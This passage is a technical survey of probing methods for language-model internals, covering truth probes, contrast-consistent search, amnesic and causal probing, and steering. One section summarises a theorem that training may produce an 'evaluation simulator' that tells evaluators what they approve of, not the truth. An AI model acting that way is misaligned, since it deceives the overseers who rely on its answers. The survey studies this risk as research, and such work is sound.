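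Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between whether a statement is true and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words. When they inserted "not" into the same statements, the correlations fell to −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country.

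In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann used negation to test Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's truth probes. Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth but leaves the other words in place, so it should reverse the output of a probe for truth but not of a probe for the association between a city and a country. According to Marks and Tegmark, the probes failed to generalise to statements containing "not", which suggests that they detected something that merely correlates with truth in their training data.

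A small model shows how this can happen even in a network that does encode truth. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let n be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The association between city and country is then t × n, because a true negated statement names a city and the wrong country. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers,

(t, c·t·n),

where c is the strength of the association relative to truth. On affirmative statements, the difference of means points along (1, c). A probe with these weights gives a negated statement the score t(1 − c²). If c is below 1, the probe classifies every negated statement correctly. If c is above 1, it gets every one of them wrong, even though its accuracy on affirmative statements is 100% in both cases.

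On negated statements, the difference of means points along (1, −c), so the cosine between the two directions is (1 − c²)/(1 + c²). It is 0.6 for c = 0.5, zero for c = 1 and −0.6 for c = 2. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements when they plotted activations from LLaMA-2-13B. Statements about cities and their negations separate along opposite directions in early layers, the directions are at right angles in later layers, and they align later still. "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separate along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. One would expect both observations if c falls with depth and with model size.

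If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the association averages to zero among both true and false statements, and the difference of means points along (1, 0). Marks and Tegmark designed their transfer experiments around this. They fitted some probes to statements about cities alone and others to the same statements plus their negations, and did the same with "larger than" and "smaller than". They tested the probes on other datasets, including Spanish translations, pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and less tidy statements from earlier work.

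As a comparison, they also fitted probes to 10,000 nonfactual texts that end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe that had learned only to recognise probable text should do badly on negated statements, because the probable ones tend to be false.

Marks and Tegmark report that probes fitted on one dataset generalise to others, and that the difference of means generalises as well as other methods. This is good evidence against rival concepts that belong to one topic or change sign under negation. But they deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements, for which "true" has the same labels as "widely believed" and "what an encyclopaedia would state". Transfer among the datasets therefore doesn't show which of the three the probes detect.

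Later work separates a statement's truth from its polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated). In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found a subspace in which activations vary with truth and polarity jointly, much as in the model with t and n. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* replicates this finding without truth labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

A supervised truth probe also needs people to label the statements. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need these labels. It turns a question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of them is right, but the method's input doesn't indicate which.

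The researcher records the activations for both texts and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second. Without this step, a probe could tell the texts apart by their last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability p, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²,

confidence loss = [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]².

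The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. With 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the consistency loss is 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.04 and the total is 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to every answer gives a consistency loss of zero but a confidence loss of 0.25. The final score for a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.85. If the total loss is zero, it stays zero when "true" and "false" are swapped throughout, so the researcher still has to find out which end of the scale means "true".

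Burns and colleagues found that simpler methods using the same pairs were nearly as accurate as CCS, which had an average accuracy of 71.2%. One method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. Its average accuracy was 69.2%. A variant of linear discriminant analysis reached 69.8%.

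This is less surprising once one writes out the variance. Let X and Y be the centred scores of the two texts along some direction. Then

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, as the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to them when the two scores have opposite signs, as consistency requires. A method that looks for high variance in the differences is therefore looking for roughly the same thing as CCS. The result depends mostly on which pairs the researcher chooses.

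Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that truth is only one of many features that satisfy the objective. Take any yes-or-no property h of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The two probabilities add up to one, and one of them is zero, so both losses are zero. The final score equals h. Values of h can be assigned to a hundred questions in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and every assignment has the same zero losses as the one that matches the truth.

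An actual probe is linear, which limits the functions it can compute. To behave as described, it has to output h after "Yes" and the opposite of h after "No", which is the XOR of h and the last word. Truth has the same form, because a text is right when its last word matches the right answer. How much the objection matters in practice therefore depends on which XORs a linear probe can read.

### Why linear probes can read XORs

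In January 2024 Samuel Marks reported that linear probes could often read the XOR of two arbitrary features from a language model's activations, even when the model had no obvious reason to compute that XOR. Marks had expected the probes to fail, because a linear probe can't read the XOR of two bits from an activation that stores only those two bits.

One explanation is that XORs become readable as a by-product of other computation. Take two features a and b, each 0 or 1, and write m₀₀, m₀₁, m₁₀ and m₁₁ for the average activation under each combination. With all four equally common, the difference of means for the XOR is

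½(m₀₁ + m₁₀) − ½(m₀₀ + m₁₁).

This is zero only if the effects of a and b simply add up. Almost any nonlinear step disturbs the sum a little. Suppose a hidden unit that responds only when both features are present adds a third number, so that the activation is (a, b, 0.1ab). Since a XOR b = a + b − 2ab, a linear probe with weights 1, 1 and −20 computes it exactly. The last weight must be large because the third number is small, and noise larger than about 0.1 in that number would ruin the result.

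The other explanation is that networks compute some XORs because those XORs are useful. For example, the truth of a statement about which country a city is in is the XOR of two simpler facts: whether the statement names the right country and whether it contains "not". The two explanations are compatible, and how much the activations vary along the XOR direction might show which one applies in a particular case. An XOR that is only a by-product should usually account for little of the variance.

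When probes can read XORs of concepts from a network, each concept has many alternatives that could fit the same training labels. If *b* is absent from all the training data, *a* and *a* XOR *b* have the same labels there, but they have opposite labels wherever *b* is present. When the network stores the XOR prominently, a probe for *a* will rely on both, like the probe that mixes truth with association. When the XOR is only a faint by-product, the probe mostly relies on *a* and should keep working when *b* appears. So probes can generalise well in practice even though their training data don't determine which concept they should find.

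### Revisions and robustness tests

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* confirms that prominence matters for CCS. With Llama-2-7B, on five datasets where CCS works well, average accuracies were 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only 60% to 70% with the consistency loss alone. The confidence loss favours directions along which activations vary a lot, and in data made of contrasting pairs, the contrast itself is often such a direction. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine of over 0.5 with the first principal component.

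The paper argues that a direction should be consistent relative to its variance, because along a direction in which nothing varies, every probability is close to 0.5 and consistency is trivial. Its revised method solves an eigenvalue problem, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. With the original method, accuracy on one set of science statements varied between random starts with a standard deviation of 10 to 16 percentage points.

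The paper's results also qualify the finding that simpler methods do almost as well. When the researchers used the activation at the answer word, the first principal component matched CCS on the easier datasets. When they used the activation at the full stop after the answer, its accuracy dropped to 51% for cities and 53% for product reviews, while the revised method reached 99% and 93%. These results don't answer the objection from Farquhar and colleagues, and the paper notes that any binary variable would be expected to be consistent.

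Adding context is another way to separate truth from concepts that coincide with it. For a sentence on its own, "true" and "true according to the text" usually have the same label. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, separated the two by adding a premise. The statement "In New York, days are shortest in December" might follow a sentence denying that December falls in New York's winter. The premise should change the output of a probe for what follows from the text, but not the output of a probe for what the model treats as true in general.

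They also added premises that should make no difference, such as unrelated sentences or strings of random characters, and divided the resulting change in probability by the change from a relevant premise. If a relevant premise raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 and a random string raises it to 0.7, the error is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. In Llama-2 and OLMo models, the probes responded to relevant premises but often to irrelevant ones too. Schouten and colleagues don't expect a feature that merely correlates with truth to behave coherently across such tests, so the errors are evidence against treating these probes as measures of belief.

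Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested CCS on pairs of harmful and safe statements. In one type of pair, the safe statement is the harmful one with "not" inserted. Their contradiction index is

p(x⁺)·p(y⁺) + p(x⁻)·p(y⁻),

where x is the safe statement, y is the harmful one, and the signs stand for an added "Yes" or "No". If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for one statement and 0.88 for its negation, and "No" the remainder, the index is 0.77. With 0.92 and 0.14 it is 0.20. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse for models that had separated harmful from safe statements consistently, but not for the others. A score that survives this replacement can't depend on the meaning of "not".

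The test also fails to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for social acceptability. In a typical pair, one statement claims that women are too emotional to lead, and the other claims that they are effective leaders in many fields. The safe statement is true, but it is also more polite and more socially acceptable, so consistent scores on such pairs are equally good evidence for either probe.

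### Predicting activations from concepts

All these probes predict a concept from the activations. One can also predict the activations from a list of concepts, as neuroscientists often do with brain recordings. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends using both methods. Predicting a concept ignores any variation in the activations that doesn't help predict the concept, whereas predicting the activations measures how much of their variation the concepts explain.

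Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, separate correlated features with what they call an encoding probe. They fit a linear regression that predicts a layer's activations from all the features at once and record the unexplained variance, 1 − R². Then they remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. If grammatical features help predict the activations only because certain words tend to have certain grammatical roles, removing them should not raise the unexplained variance as long as the word features remain.

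Encoding probes can separate correlated concepts, but they need some inputs on which the concepts differ, and enough of them to detect a small effect. Suppose an activation equals the value of a concept T, and a rival concept U has a correlation of ρ with T. Both have a variance of 1. Removing U from the probe doesn't change the fit, because T explains all the variance. Without T, U explains only a share ρ² of the variance, so the unexplained share rises from zero to 1 − ρ². This is 0.19 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.02 for ρ = 0.99. For ρ = 1 it is zero, so neither concept appears to contribute anything.

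Shen and colleagues tested BERT and several versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. In the encoding probe on the basic wav2vec2, removing the features for speech sounds raised the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. Ordinary probes on the same model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but this difference does not show that the model mainly encodes who is speaking.

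By this measure, the upper layers of a version trained to identify speakers contained almost nothing but speaker identity, yet an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there well above the baseline. A probe can read a feature accurately even when that feature accounts for only a small part of the variance.

For grammar, removing either the grammatical features or the word vectors raised the unexplained variance in BERT and in the speech models. Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntactic information beyond what the words explain. This is better evidence than an ordinary probe could give, but it depends on how well the word vectors describe the words. The study used fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. If BERT distinguishes two senses of a word and the senses differ in grammatical role, the grammatical features could account for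 variance that comes from the difference in meaning.

Comparisons between groups of features also depend on how many numbers describe each group. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors for the basic speech model from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution of words fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to about 29%. They therefore trusted comparisons of the same features across models more than comparisons between groups of features.

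### The impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge

Truth and "what a human evaluator would call true" coincide wherever the evaluator makes no mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem about training an AI agent to answer questions honestly. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. One of their examples is an agent trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct.

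They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which others, what the agent observes and what earns a reward. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, and the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes. The theorem has three further conditions:

1. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.
2. That guess is right throughout training but wrong in at least one situation outside it.
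3. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that answer optimally in the training situations.

Under these conditions, the training strategy may produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives the answers the evaluator would approve of. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. During training, the same answers are optimal for both, so an agent that always pursues the second goal is among the optimal agents, and an indifferent strategy may output it. When the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer even though it has the information to give the right one.

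Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them. Every agent that answers optimally is then an evaluation simulator, because an agent earns the full reward only if it matches the mistakes.

The main theorem establishes a risk, and it depends heavily on its third condition. If a training method happens to favour honest agents, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, the theorem doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as ruling out any strategy that guarantees honesty using only the agent's behaviour. They leave interpretability methods to future work.

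The theorem doesn't cover probes, which read activations and don't train the agent. But the argument carries over to a truth probe fitted to human labels. If the labels are all correct, a probe for truth and a probe for the labeller's opinion fit them equally well. The proof also requires that the probe family contain both, and the fitting procedure must not favour either one. For linear probes, these conditions may not hold. A network might encode truth in a linearly readable form but not the labeller's opinion, in which case the fit can only find truth. It might also encode both, with the opinion more prominent. Which of these holds is an empirical question about the network, and nobody can answer it with labels on which the two concepts agree.

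### Separating rivals one at a time

A natural way to tell which concept a probe detects is to test it on inputs where only one of the concepts is present. On such inputs, a binary prediction that is right about one concept is wrong about the other, so the probe's two accuracies add up to 100%. For example, a probe that was fitted to outdoor dogs and gets 90% for "dog" on indoor dogs and empty gardens gets only 10% for "outdoors". The probe has to stay fixed during this test, because refitting it on the new inputs would show only that the activations contain the concept, not that the original probe had found it.

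*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies vision-language-action models for controlling robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data from the training distribution. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also works after someone changes the parts of the input on which the feature depends. For example, a probe trained to predict task progress could be predicting the time since the robot started instead. A run in which the robot gets stuck would help tell these apart, because time passes without progress. Neither kind of decodability shows that the model uses the feature, which has to be tested with interventions.

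Negation, irrelevant premises and shared Bible passages are all populations of this kind, and each has excluded at least one rival. No finite series of tests can exclude every rival, but this is true of evidence for any general claim, and the rivals that remain after many varied tests are mostly contrived. Philosophers discuss the same problem for the content of thoughts. Two practical difficulties are more pressing. Someone has to think of a rival before it can be tested, and a low score on a new population is ambiguous, because the probe may have found the rival, a mixture of the rival and the right concept, or the right concept in a form that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

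Truth and human opinion are especially hard to separate, because the test needs questions that people get wrong but whose answers the researcher knows. Researchers can create such questions. For the agent that judges code, they could plant subtle bugs, check that engineers who don't know about them approve the code, and then take a probe fitted on easy cases and see whether its output matches the engineers' judgment. But planted bugs may differ from bugs that nobody has noticed, which are the ones people would most like a truth probe for.

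## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find the right concept in an activation h without revealing whether the network does anything with it. Suppose the network's last step computes its output as c·h, and a probe predicts tense perfectly from w·h, where w has length 1. Deleting the direction w turns h into h − (w·h)w, so the output changes by

−(w·h)(c·w).

If c and w are at right angles, this is zero for every input. The activation carries information about tense, but the output doesn't depend on that information.

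### Properties the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which they had made a property useless, then probed for it. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs from the full dataset. They then fitted tense probes on separate past- and present-tense sentences.

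The tense probe was 82.8% accurate on a recurrent network that averages its hidden states when the network had been trained only on past-tense pairs, and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained the ordinary way. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with only singular subjects and with only singular objects. Across four network designs and all three properties, removing the variation from the training data never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points.

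Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the recurrent network started from random vectors and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on tense was 61.4%, compared with 82.5% with pretrained vectors. But even with random vectors, accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing, at 63.1% for the past-tense network and 63.8% for its comparison network.

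This design ensures that tense couldn't help with the task, but the networks' answers to present-tense pairs could still depend on tense. They were trained without such pairs, so nothing taught them to ignore the difference in tense.

A probe can detect information that a network does not need for its task. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on an artificial task, judging whether two strings of the letters a and b start with the same letter. They inserted a c after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so training included strings with and without a c throughout, but the difference did not help with the task. A probe could still tell which strings contained a c with accuracy considerably above chance, though less so in smaller networks. None of the networks in the study was a transformer.

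### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use by removing a property and watching what happens to the output. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that this probe has nothing left to read. For a single weight vector w, this means replacing h with h − (w·h/|w|²)w.
3. Fit a new probe to the result and project again. Stop when a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
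4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how its predictions change.

Steps 1 to 3 are an existing algorithm called iterative nullspace projection. Any large enough change to an activation could harm predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the first experiment the word was visible in the input, and BERT got 94% right before they removed anything. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

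| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
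| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and named entities matter for word prediction, while phrase boundaries do not. The evidence is strong for parts of speech but much weaker for dependency labels, because removing 738 random directions reduces accuracy almost as much as removing the dependency-label information. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training, removing dependency labels erased the entire activation, and the random control gave the same accuracy of 4.7%.

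The study's best-known finding is that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's effect on word prediction (p = 0.871). This finding is based on only six properties, and it changes when probe accuracy is measured relative to guessing. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction is −0.09, but it rises to 0.77 if the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats guessing. Named entities, for example, have the highest probe accuracy, but guessing alone gets 86.1%. Both correlations are hard to interpret because the number of removed directions also differs greatly between properties.

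The results for phrase boundaries are better evidence that a probe can succeed on information that a later step ignores. Probes beat guessing by about 25 points, yet removing information about the boundaries slightly improved BERT's word prediction. This result covers only the step after the last layer. BERT might have used phrase boundaries earlier, since removing information about phrase ends did more harm at layer 6 than at any other layer when the words to be predicted were hidden.

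A property can also matter most where it is hard to read. When words were hidden from the model, removing information about their coarse parts of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read this information accurately only towards the last layers. The damage also varied by part of speech. Removing the information at the last layer reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

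### Two encodings of grammatical number

Many kinds of information could help a model predict words. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, start with a behaviour that requires grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb has to agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They hid the verb from BERT and counted a success if BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". BERT does well on this task, so it must use information about the subject's number, but this doesn't show which of the encodings found by probes it relies on.

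"Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number" used iterative nullspace projection to remove grammatical number from BERT's representation of either the noun or the masked verb. Where later layers couldn't recover the lost information, BERT made more agreement errors, which is good evidence that it relies on a linear encoding of number.

BERT uses different encodings for nouns and verbs. The weight vectors of noun probes and verb probes pointed in somewhat opposite directions in the first six layers and were mostly at right angles in later layers. When Lasri and colleagues removed the verb directions from the noun, agreement didn't suffer, and removing the noun directions from the hidden verb had little effect either. These results also serve as a control, because they show that removing some directions isn't harmful in itself.

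A probe fitted to nouns and verbs together extracted nearly all the information about number from both. Removing its directions at the noun harmed agreement, but removing them at the hidden verb had little effect. No one could have told from the joint probe's excellent accuracy alone that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs.

Interventions at different layers also show when the information moves. Removing number at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, and removing it at the hidden verb hurt agreement only after layer 9, so the verb position must have received the information by then. Stopping the verb from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, while stopping all words from attending to the noun lowered it by up to about 40%, so much of the information reaches the verb through other words. Blocking attention in just one layer had almost no effect in either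 case.

### Information under the model's own distribution

These studies use fitted classifiers to decide when a property is gone. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead calculate information from a language model's own next-word probabilities. They split each activation into a concept part, H_C, in a chosen subspace, and the rest, H_N, at right angles to that subspace. They then measure how much information each part gives about C, the next word's concept value, such as singular or plural.

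Correlations between concepts make it hard to erase only one of them. Suppose a model writes only "goes", 70% of the time, and "walk", 30% of the time. One component of its activation encodes whether the verb is singular or plural, and another encodes which verb comes next. Removing the first component leaves all 0.88 bits of information about grammatical number, because it can still be inferred from the choice of verb. Erasing that information completely would require removing the information about the verb as well.

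Guerner and colleagues solve this by recombining parts from different contexts. They define a distribution in which the two parts are independent,

q(h_C, h_N) = p(h_C) · p(h_N),

and let the model predict the next word from each combination. The part that encodes "walk" now meets a singular concept part 70% of the time, just as the part for "go" does. If the model produces "walks" in those cases, the verb no longer reveals number, and the remaining information is zero.

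A good concept subspace should meet four criteria under q. Erasure means that the part of the activation outside the subspace contains no information about the concept, and encapsulation means that the part inside contains all the information the activation has about it. The other two criteria concern information about the next word X when the concept value is already known. Containment means that the part inside the subspace adds no information about X, and stability means that the part outside preserves all the information the full activation has about X.

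The table gives the results for grammatical number in English and gender in French, on a scale where 1 is ideal. A ratio can exceed 1 because its two quantities are computed under different distributions, q and the model's ordinary distribution.

| Criterion | Should be zero | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | I_q(C;H_N) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
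| Encapsulation | I_q(C;H) − I_q(C;H_C) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | I_q(X;H_C\|C) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | I_q(X;H\|C) − I_q(X;H_N\|C) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

For grammatical number in English, a single direction contains about half of the information about the concept, and removing it does little other damage. The researchers also used this direction to control the output. They replaced only an activation's component along it, using components from contexts with, for example, a plural verb. The models then preferred the plural form almost as often as they normally prefer the correct form. The same procedure failed for grammatical gender in French, which the researchers attribute to a weaker model.

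Searching for the subspace that best meets the criteria takes too much computation, so Guerner and colleagues still needed a fitted method. They found their subspaces with LEACE, a standard method of linear erasure, and used the criteria only to evaluate them. The researchers can't tell whether the shortfalls come from LEACE or from information that isn't encoded linearly.

### Changing the meaning of the training data

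In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) consider a different intervention, on a model's training data. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each text contains the grid before and after the program runs and the actions, such as moving forward or turning right, but not the grids in between. They probed for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces a rock at these hidden stages.

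A probe might learn to run the programs itself. To isolate the model's contribution, one could train a second model on texts in which the actions have altered meanings M′ instead of their real meanings M. Let acc(A,B) be a probe's accuracy at predicting states computed with meanings B from a model trained on texts with meanings A. One would then test whether acc(M,M) exceeds acc(M′,M).

Jin and Rinard prove that the second model isn't necessary if M′ is a valid baseline, which requires

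acc(M′,M′) ≥ acc(M,M) and acc(M,M′) ≥ acc(M′,M).

One can then keep the original model, recompute the labels with M′ and refit the probe. If acc(M,M) is greater than acc(M,M′), the second condition implies that acc(M,M) is also greater than acc(M′,M), and the first implies that acc(M′,M′) is greater than acc(M,M′). Training on either set of meanings therefore makes the matching states easier to predict.

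Under the altered meanings, the instruction to turn right means turn left, the instruction to turn left means move forward, and the instruction to move forward means turn right. The two sets of meanings are equally hard for a language model to learn, so the conditions hold. The table shows approximate results for probes with one and two hidden layers. Some hidden states come after as many actions as complete training programs contain. The model saw grids from that stage during training, as final grids, but never saw those from the other stages.

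| Hidden states | Hidden layers in the probe | Accuracy | Lead over altered meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stages where training programs end | 1 | 48% | 12 points |
| At stages where training programs end | 2 | 51% | 15 points |
| At other stages | 1 | 52% | 4 points |
| At other stages | 2 | 58% | 7 points |

Accuracy is higher at the other stages, but less of it is attributable to the model's training. The estimate also depends on the choice of altered meanings. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the lead was close to zero, because the new labels were mostly mirror images of the old ones. They argue that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough, which is true for showing that an effect exists but not for estimating its size.

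The experiment shows that the meanings behind the training texts shaped the hidden states. It doesn't test whether the model uses those states when it writes a program. Testing that would require changing the states and checking which actions the model writes next. The method also needs a world in which the concept works differently. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that such a world is hard to imagine for parts of speech, since nobody knows what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

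### Detecting a concept and steering with it

If a probe finds the direction a model uses, adding that direction to an activation should change the output in the expected way. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that uses the Gemma 2 language models to test how well methods detect whether a text contains a concept and how well they steer the model towards writing about it.

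Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer the model, followed by finetuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Linear probes detected them almost as well but steered worse. So how well a direction detects a concept doesn't reliably predict how well it will steer the model.

One reason is that the probe's direction can differ from the direction that adds only the concept. In the earlier example, the activations were (1 + n, n) with the concept and (n, n) without it, and the best probe pointed along (1, −1) to cancel the unrelated feature n. Adding (1, 0) to (n, n) gives (1 + n, n), which switches the concept on and changes nothing else. Adding half of (1, −1) raises the probe's score by the same amount but gives (n + ½, n − ½), which is the activation of an input with the concept and an unrelated feature of n − ½ instead of n.

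Steering can also work through a direction that the model doesn't ordinarily use for the concept. For example, steering a model towards refusal could raise its refusal rate by making it treat every request as dangerous.

### Which claims interventions support

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The first rung covers associations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the third covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one.

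Their main example is refusal. A probe can show that refusal can be decoded from a layer. An intervention can show that changing that layer changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim, on the third rung, would be that for a particular prompt that got a harmful answer, the model would have refused if the activation had been changed in a certain way.

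Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing sufficient causes with necessary ones. If changing a component changes the behaviour, that component is sufficient to influence the behaviour, but other components might produce the same behaviour without it.

A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them and found that about half allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. This figure depends on how the study interprets common verbs. It counts "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, but a researcher who uses it to mean only that a linear probe beats a baseline hasn't overstated anything. The study acknowledges that such wording may just be a convention of the field.

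Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a single prompt, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. It is harder to establish which concept the researcher changed. A steering vector might combine several concepts, and running the prompt again doesn't reveal which of them made the difference. Joshi and colleagues also raise this problem, and their argument here is convincing.

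### Choices that remain in an intervention

The choice of labels, examples and probes still matters in an intervention, even though the final test is the network's response rather than the probe's result. The researcher has to choose what to put into the activation, which part of it to change and which behaviour to measure.

Suppose an activation contains a number t, which is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the model gives a plural verb the probability σ(4t − 2). The table shows the probability of the correct verb form when we replace t in different ways.

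| Replacement for t | Singular subjects | Plural subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Average, 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Value of the opposite number | 12% | 12% |

When the test uses singular subjects, inserting the opposite value causes a drop of 76 points, but a researcher who inserted 0 instead would conclude that the model doesn't use t.

The choice of subspace can also hide an effect. If the activation contains two copies of t and the model writes a plural verb whenever at least one of them is 1, removing either copy alone changes nothing. Only removing both shows that they can influence the output. Iterative nullspace projection keeps removing linear copies until none is left, but it may also remove much more than the concept.

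The choice of behaviour matters because a property can be irrelevant to one output and essential to another. For example, a property that doesn't affect the next word may still affect the rest of the paragraph. An average can also hide where the effect occurs, as with BERT's conjunctions and nouns.

### Damage to correlated concepts and unfamiliar activations

Concepts that often coincide are hard to separate by removal, just as they are by probing. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, t and u, which agree on 90% of inputs, and the model's output depends only on u. To test whether the model uses t, a researcher trains a probe that predicts t perfectly, and the projection removes t. The next probe still predicts t with 90% accuracy from u, so the projection removes u as well. The model's accuracy then falls to chance, although it never used t.

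Removing random directions wouldn't expose this mistake, because doing so would rarely remove much of u in a large activation space. Elazar and colleagues use a second control that helps more: they give the correct labels back to the network as an extra input, retrain its output step and check whether performance recovers. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency information had destroyed other information too. In the example with t and u, however, returning t would restore 90% accuracy, and the researcher could easily mistake this for confirmation that the model uses t.

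Interventions can also create activations that no input produces. If two numbers in an activation are always equal, setting one to 0 and leaving the other at 1 gives the next layer an input that never occurred in training. The layer's response reflects the network's weights, but may have little to do with how the network handles ordinary text. Removing 738 of 768 directions is an extreme case. Inserting values from real inputs helps because each value then occurs in practice, but the combination may not. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that their independent distribution q includes pairs with zero probability under the model.

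One check compares the effect of an intervention on activations with the effect of an edit to the text. The CEBaB benchmark contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change only the opinion on one aspect, such as the food or the noise. A good intervention should change a classifier's predictions in the same way as the rewrite. Guerner and colleagues measured the error in the direction of the change for classifiers that predict a review's rating on a five-point scale. For BERT, inserting new concept values after LEACE reduced this error to 0.58, from 0.77 with removal alone. For GPT-2, it reduced the error only from 1.00 to 0.99, while the best other method reached 0.59.

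## What representing a concept requires beyond carrying information

Suppose BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. Harding uses this example in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* to show that some explanations need activations that can be wrong, as well as carry information and affect the output. Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", but philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for internal states that stand for something and help explain what a system does, including its mistakes.

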